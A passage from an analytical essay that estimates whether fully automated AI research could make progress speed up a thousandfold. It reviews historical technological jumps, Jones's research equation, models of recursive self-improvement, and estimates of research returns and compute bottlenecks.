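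Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they allow for papers without references. In 2026, researchers still disputed how much of it reflects a change in science. Even a real decline would be weak evidence about the pace of discovery, because the index measures citations, not how much scientists have learned. The figures for chips, crops and drugs are much better evidence that progress now takes more effort.

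### Sudden jumps in past technologies

All of this concerns gradual trends, and a believer in take-off might answer that breakthroughs are exceptions to trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers continued until 2020, examined how often such exceptions occur. The researchers collected technologies that people thought had advanced suddenly, chose measures for which they could find data, and projected each earlier trend forward to see how many years ahead of it the new technology was. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 at once, the jump was worth about 100 years of progress.

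The researchers studied 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than a hundred. Many of the jumps came in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear, and only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, these numbers are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition around 2012, had a jump of more than ten years.

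Nuclear weapons are the most impressive case, a thousandfold leap in one property of one technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500 times its power, a jump worth some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) links the jump to an enormous investment and to a new physical phenomenon, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

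Several of the other leaps look smaller when examined in detail. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was worth over 2,000 years of progress for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but that did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. AI could produce a similar jump if it improves gradually for years and then becomes able to do the last part of a researcher's job.

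The study also describes how the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola with a singularity in the late 1860s, when size would become infinite. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which was roughly the hyperbola's value for a decade later. Its owners never filled the holds, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

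Thousandfold acceleration also requires a lasting increase in speed, not just a jump. AI Impacts found that the pace changed in a few trends.

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year | 14 times |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
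| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 times |

The largest of these speed-ups is about a hundredfold, and it applies to a single record. The fast periods also ended. The airspeed record of 1976 and the land speed record of 1997 both stood for decades.

### Harder discoveries or remaining bottlenecks

Two things could explain why such large gains in tools brought so little progress. Discovery may get harder over time, because people find the easy things first. Or the steps that the new tools didn't speed up may have limited progress, even if discovery is no harder than before. Both could be true in the same field, but they have very different implications for a breakthrough that automates thinking.

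Scannell's account of the drug industry mostly supports the idea of a bottleneck. He sees no shortage of compounds or biological targets, and approvals rose where genetics made it easier to predict what would work. The effect of cheap generic drugs fits better with the idea that discovery gets harder, since past successes raise the standard for new drugs. Progress in chips is harder to explain by a bottleneck, because engineers used better computers at nearly every stage of design and manufacture, and the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers.

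An optimist about AI can fairly reply that in all these cases the tools left the thinking to people. Researchers with sequencing machines still had to decide which genes to study, and those with supercomputers still had to notice when a theory was wrong. If human thought was the bottleneck, the disappointing record of earlier tools is weak evidence about AI. No past technology can settle this, because none has automated all the thinking that research requires.

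If discovery gets harder, however, even a thousandfold increase in thinking soon loses much of its effect. Suppose, using Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy, that each year's worth of progress makes further progress about 5 per cent harder. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and stayed there, progress would at first be a thousand times faster, but only 500 times faster after a week and about 19 times faster after a year. The first year would bring about 77 years of progress, and the second only another 13. A century of progress would take a little over three years instead of 37 days.

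That would still be the most extraordinary period in the history of science. But to hold the pace at a thousand times, research effort would have to keep doubling about every five days. The calculation could overstate progress because it assumes that a thousand times the effort immediately gives a thousand times the progress, with no duplicated work. But it also holds effort fixed after the first jump, which could understate progress, since AI researchers might improve AI and so increase their own numbers or ability. Research also gets harder much more slowly for each doubling of performance in chips, and perhaps in AI software.

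If bottlenecks are the main problem, automating thinking could speed up research only as far as the steps that nobody can shorten allow. It could still help far more than automating any one tool, because every stage of research involves thinking. In drug research, much of the delay could remain. According to Scannell, proposing treatments for the hard diseases is already fairly easy, and a thousand times as many proposals would mostly lengthen the queue for testing. AI would help much more if it could predict which treatments work, but he expects only modest gains in the near term, because the biological data are poor and better data take time and money to collect.

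He was writing mainly about AI as a way to find patterns in existing data. Part of his objection might not apply to a system that could design the missing experiments, though somebody would still have to carry them out. Incentives would also be a problem. A company that builds a better laboratory model of a disease can't keep most of the benefit, because competitors can copy the approach once a trial shows that a treatment works. AI would lower the cost of building such models but wouldn't remove that problem.

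Progress in mathematics can distinguish the two explanations, because mathematics needs almost no experiments. If only bottlenecks outside thinking hold science back, mathematics should speed up about as much as thinking does and stay fast. If discovery gets harder, AI should solve many problems quickly and then slow down as the easier ones run out.

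## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing progress

A thousandfold jump in research effort soon loses its effect if effort then stays fixed while discoveries get harder. AI systems that do AI research would keep adding to the effort, and models of recursive self-improvement compare this gain with the rising difficulty of the research.

The simplest example, which Ord retells in simplified form, goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and they need two years to double the speed of those chips. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … comes to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The pace of improvement reaches ten times its starting value after about 3.6 years, and a thousand times its starting value a day and a half before the four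 years are up.

The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. Human computer scientists were doubling computing power per dollar about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the doubling time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. As computing got cheaper, a fixed budget would add more artificial scientists each year. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of all the human computer scientists at the starting price, his equations reached infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that budget they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.

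Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity because, he wrote, infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. He estimated instead that the research community would be at least 100 times as large after 11 years. He compared the result to getting a century of inventions in one year. This comparison assumes that 100 times the research labour gives 100 times the progress. In his equations, a community of that size would also double computing power per dollar every two weeks, although new kinds of chip need new factories.

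The equations also leave out the rising difficulty of research. Suppose each doubling needs 14 per cent more researchers than the one before, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips. Each doubling in the simplified example then takes 57 per cent as long as the last instead of half as long, and the total rises from 4 years to about 4.7. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. If it needed more than twice as much, each doubling would take longer than the last.

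In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky informally described this balance as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He compared it to a nuclear reactor, where engineers track *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the equivalent for AI would be a "fizzle". With *k* slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy, and with *k* far above 1 there would be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought an explosion plausible because an AI system could use the gains from science to make itself larger or faster, which people have never been able to do with their brains. He left the formula for these returns as an open problem.

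### The equation for ideas

Most recent models take their formula from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves per year, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them solve the same problems or get in each other's way. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

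growth rate of *A* = *δ* *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves. If *β* is 1, it halves each time technology doubles.

Jones argued that growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising. The growth rate stays constant if *L*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, which happens when technology grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research labour. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of effort eventually brings one and a half doublings of technology, a 2.8-fold improvement.

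For AI, *A* can stand for how efficiently the software uses computing power. If AI systems do all the research, *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the available computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Better software now has two opposite effects. It supplies more labour, which multiplies the growth rate by *A*^*λ*, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides it by *A*^*β*. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

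| *λ* − *β* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 5.9 months | 7.7 months | 4.3 years | no limit |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | no limit |
| 0.39 | 3.4 months | 2.6 months | 12 days | 19 months |
| 1 | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 6 hours | 9 months |

The simplified version of Solomonoff's example follows the pattern in the bottom row because it has no duplicated work (*λ* = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (*β* = 0). In the top row, software still keeps improving, but at a slowing rate.

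Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to estimate *r* from past growth rates. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, *r* is above 1, and the loop should accelerate once AI does all the work.

Notation differs between papers. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent of *A* in d*A*/d*t*, which is 1 + *λ* − *β*. This exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1, but the two numbers are usually different. For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

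### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used the equation to estimate how quickly fully automated AI research would speed up. Their co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged earlier estimates for three fields of AI research to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so the pace of software progress is proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They took the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, from recent trends.

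Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine doublings, added up the time each would take and got 17 months. They stopped there, but the same formula can be used to calculate the time to a thousandfold increase.

| Pace of software progress | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency needed | 8.5 | 17.0 | 25.6 |
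| Total gain in efficiency | 370 times | 134,000 times | 49 million times |
| Time since full automation | 17.1 months | 18.8 months | 19.0 months |
| Length of the next doubling | 14 days | 33 hours | 3 hours |
| Time left before the infinite point | 1.9 months | 6 days | 14 hours |

The thousandfold pace arrives less than two months after the tenfold pace, though it takes three times as many doublings to reach. On a hyperbola, the time left before the pace becomes infinite shrinks in proportion as the pace rises. When the pace is ten times its starting value, a tenth of the 19 months is left, so all further acceleration has to fit into that tenth. Von Foerster's population formula failed in the same part of its curve.

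Many of the formula's omissions matter most at the end, when a doubling would take three hours but training a leading AI system can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention two ways round this, improving a model after its main training and making the training more efficient, but say it is unclear how far these can go. The formula also puts no limit on software progress, although *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. At the present pace, 25.6 doublings would take nearly ten years, which is not an absurd amount of progress to expect, but nobody knows whether a further 49-millionfold gain is physically possible.

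The value of 1.40 for *λ* is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Ord and others assume that *λ* is at most 1. Steady growth in the past constrains the ratio of *λ* to *β* much better than either number alone. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace and another two and a half months to reach the thousandfold pace. These times are not very different from the earlier ones, but the efficiency gain needed for the thousandfold pace rises from a factor of 49 million to about 60 billion.

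The size of the first jump is another difficulty. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In tests of AI research, models used around 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands.

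If *λ* is 1 in the equation, a jump from thousands of researchers to millions would immediately make software progress about a thousand times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting from the present pace, and any other choice would be hard to defend. Economists have tested the equation on research that grows by a few per cent a year, and it may not apply to enormous workforces. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so the last million researchers might contribute little.

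Chan and colleagues point out that even if all of this turned out well, AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Improvement in rounds

In Jones's equation, every gain immediately makes researchers more productive. Ord objects that AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each system before it can work on its successor. The length of a round (the generation time) makes a big difference even when the gain per round is the same.

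The reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison is the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of neutrons are released late, as the fragments of split atoms decay, and the reaction needed those late neutrons to keep going. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

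Ord proves a theorem about when improvement in rounds can reach an infinite point. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

In one of Ord's examples, capability grows extremely fast but does not become infinite in a finite time. The first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and a system with capability *A* produces a successor 2^*A* times as capable. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has more than 600 digits. It remains finite after any number of years because the total time needed, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit as rounds are added. Ten rounds take 2.9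 years and a million take 14.4.

In an example that meets both conditions, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* units of capability. The generation times add up to about 101 years, and capability passes every finite level before then. But the first million generations, which take 13.5 years, add only about 14 units.

Over the next few decades, then, the system without an infinite point would be by far the more dramatic of the two. The theorem rules out an infinite point, which hardly anyone expects, but it does not rule out a thousandfold acceleration, which is finite. Ord's account of generation time is more relevant to that possibility. He expects the generation time to fall towards some minimum as machines take over the work. Growth would speed up during that period, continue as a very fast exponential once the minimum was reached, and level off as the systems approached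 their limits. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, dividing the generation time by a thousand makes progress a thousand times faster. Starting from six months, that would require a generation time of about four and a half hours.

A minimum time for each round greatly slows progress in Chan and colleagues' example. If every new system takes three months, however good its designers are, and only finished systems do research, the example's values for *λ* and *β* give a tenfold pace, measured in doublings of efficiency per month, after a little over three years instead of 17 months. A thousandfold pace takes about seven years, and by then efficiency would have to be more than 10^600 times its starting value, which no physical machine could achieve. A thousandfold speed-up therefore requires more than an *r* above 1, because most of the work would also have to move to much shorter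 rounds.

Some rounds are already short, such as when an AI system takes seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools. Ord doubts that this would lead to much progress without changes to the model itself, because such software is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. At the other extreme, replacing the method that manufacturers use to print advanced chips could take decades.

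Ord also warns that a measure of AI performance can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between an AI system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making any, even if the tasks are easy. Much the same is true of the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

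### Chips and money

AI could improve more than software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

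Two feedback loops can together accelerate progress even if neither could alone. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and *r* is 0.7 for each. With either loop alone, progress would slow down. But research labour depends on the speed of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the labour would produce 0.7 doublings of each, and so 1.4 further doublings of labour. Because this is more than one, progress would accelerate.

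The returns to chip research have been much higher than that. Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips implies that each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, though their measure of effort includes equipment as well as labour. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would become. The chip loops look stronger, but each round takes much longer because a new generation of chips can require years of construction,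 so an acceleration within months would have to come mainly from software.

Growth in the model seems to accelerate with surprisingly little automation. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 8 per cent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate and 13 per cent makes growth explosive. In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

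Both results depend on how the model combines human and AI labour. It assumes that each doubling of AI labour raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human labour becomes by comparison. If AI does 13 per cent of tasks, a thousand times as much AI labour raises output about 2.5-fold, and adding more keeps raising it. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 13 per cent of the work instantly, the project goes only 15 per cent faster. Real research probably falls between the two.

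Davidson and colleagues also consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, in which case the speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks automated on any given date. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the infinite point, so growth that is explosive in the model could look ordinary for a long time.

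### More researchers or better ones

The equation *L* = *C* × *A* treats better AI as if it were simply more AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that this is implausible. The equation implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

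An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

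The model also shows that a thousandfold increase in research capacity would require automating nearly all research tasks. Even if the automated tasks were done with unlimited efficiency, the tasks that only people can do would limit the increase. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, automating half of all tasks raises research capacity at most about sixfold. Automating 90 per cent raises it at most about 370-fold, and a thousandfold increase requires about 93 per cent. If tasks cannot make up for one another at all, the limits for 50 and 90 per cent are only twofold and tenfold, and a thousandfold increase requires 99.9 per cent. Because of duplicated work, actual progress would increase less than capacity.

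When Tadepalli fitted the model to recent data, capability appeared to be improving more than fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency was almost exactly at the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

Even this model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so that one excellent attempt is worth some number of adequate ones. Solomonoff, by contrast, expected in 1985 that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking. If he was right, better AI would add more to research than these equations allow. But Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power needed for experiments, which could limit research however many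 researchers there are and however good they become.

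## Estimates of how research effort and computing power turn into progress

Fully automated AI research accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so economists estimate *r* from research done by people and assume that AI researchers would face the same returns. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, *r* is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort every 18, *r* is 2.

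### Efficiency gains and researcher numbers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several estimates that the research group Epoch AI made from past data. The estimate most relevant to modern AI is for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's median estimate of *r* was 1.4, which corresponds to research effort doubling about every 13 months.

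| What researchers were improving | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve large logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The 90 per cent range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so either an explosion or a fizzle is possible. Eth and Davidson added a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. Efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which gives an *r* of about 4. But few programmers invent algorithms, so their numbers may be a poor measure of the effort that went into inventing them.

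Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement, and these adjustments shaped the final range at least as much as the data did. They thought *r* might be up to twice as high because improvements after the main training multiply the gains from better training, and up to twice as high again because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the past gains with ever more computing power, which they would not have in an explosion driven by software alone.

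The two ends of that range lead to very different outcomes, but progress can be fast for a year even if *r* is below 1. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation, about six times as fast as Eth and Davidson estimate for 2025. If *r* is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. But the pace is fastest at the start and never comes close to a thousandfold speed-up. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

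Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues, whose 17-month path to a tenfold pace depends on these estimates, report that the central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its whole 90 per cent range was above 1.

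The weakest part of the data is the measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, which leaves out people who train models without publishing, as well as ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers that owe a great deal to work on image recognition, but papers on image recognition don't count as research on language. The measure of progress is also poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant, although the arrival of models that reason step by step may have sped it up.

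Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. On these figures, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* is about 0.96. The estimate leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise *r*.

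### Whether labour can replace computing power

An *r* above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for experiments. Let *L* be research labour and *C* experiment compute, both starting at 1. If they count equally and each can stand in for the other to some extent, research output might be

√(*L* × *C*)

With *C* fixed, a thousandfold gain in output then takes a million times the labour. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a better formula might be

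2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

Here unlimited labour at most doubles output, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to labour and capital across the whole economy. In the table, labour and compute have equal weight, and compute is held fixed.

| Elasticity | Output from 1,000 times the labour | Labour needed for 1,000 times the output |
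|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | about 3,100 times |
| 1, as in √(*L* × *C*) | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | impossible: output rises at most 32-fold |
| 0.5, as in 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*) | 2 times | impossible: output rises at most twofold |

The elasticity of 0.83 corresponds to an example in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold gain on fixed compute is impossible for any elasticity below about 0.91. It can therefore be ruled out even if labour and compute are only slightly worse substitutes than the square-root formula assumes.

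Even the square-root formula makes acceleration harder, because doubling labour then has only half its usual effect and *r* has to be above 2. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, *r* has to be above 3, and none of their estimates of *r* is that high.

### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily use computing in place of researchers should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on computing. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the amount of computing it uses per researcher.

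The companies bought far more computing per researcher. For every 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing, the amount per researcher rose by about 2.6 per cent, an elasticity of 2.58 (top row of the table). On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes, and limited compute would not stop an explosion.

The conclusion reverses if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The amount of computing used by leading models grew faster than its price fell, so such experiments became more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading model uses a thousand times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. The companies paid the higher price instead of relying on researchers and small tests, which suggests that they needed large experiments as well as researchers. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.10.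 A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Better software would not relieve this shortage. It reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more advanced leading model with the same chips, and the experiments have to scale up with it. Whitfill and Wu found that, with an elasticity below 1, growth becomes explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have caused explosive growth by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

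Neither estimate is solid, as there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because the new figure is below 1, it would limit the gain from unlimited labour, to about 325-fold with equal weights, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

The estimate near zero has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which leaves very little for prices to explain. The ratio itself is doubtful, since an Epoch AI estimate puts 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 into experiments and only 10 per cent into final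 training runs. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were the same every year, but a changing ratio could badly distort the result.

I would not put much weight on either number. How well small experiments predict large ones matters more. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That is encouraging, although predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new design will work at that size at all.

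Experiments could provide better evidence than these company records. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Testing whether the discoveries work in the largest models would be harder, because few organisations can afford to train such models.

### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that it replaced in language models, by training both at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At the computing levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. Some other improvements, such as a better method of adjusting the network during training, seemed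 to help equally at every size.

A researcher limited to small models would have seen only part of the transformer's advantage. Overall, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 98-fold and less than eightfold. Estimates of *r* based on the largest models may therefore be too high for research on a fixed set of computers.

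Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of how a lack of computing power could hold back progress. Suppose AI capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless compute also increases.

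They also give a good reason why the past may be a poor guide. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with it. If the supply stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find. Some of the difference between large and small models could be due to what researchers chose to work on rather than to a law of nature.

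### How far research can run in parallel

Jones's equation has no upper limit on how much research people can do at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of software progress in five minutes.

Ho and Whitfill describe a different equation, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the effect of research effort depends on how good the software already is. Today's discoveries have to build on yesterday's, so adding researchers helps less and less until the software improves. Suppose software quality and research effort combine as *L* and *C* do in the formula 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*). If the two start out equal, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the growth rate. If research effort could substitute more easily for software quality, the limit could be thirtyfold or a thousandfold. Trammell developed the theory further in *The Bounded Parallelizability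 of R&D* (July 2026), but his equation is harder to fit to data than Jones's.

With such a limit, most of the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI might be able to run would add little unless they thought faster than people or had better ideas.

There is a little evidence on what happens when more AI labour goes into one problem. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of work per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI that can do only part of a researcher's job will run out of easy improvements, so tests like this do not show what would happen with AI that could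 do the whole job.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They took *r* to be about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year. They estimated from past scores that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

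For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which means about 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure has been about 9 per cent at most. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. To pass the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

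An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the last five points, the return on those points was about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The estimate of *r* is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

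Passing the threshold might lead only to a short burst of progress. As with Amdahl's law, the steps in training that AI doesn't improve would soon limit the gains. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration could be limited to work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as optimising algorithms and some mathematics. AI would then improve rapidly at AI research without becoming as useful in biology.

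### Naam's objection

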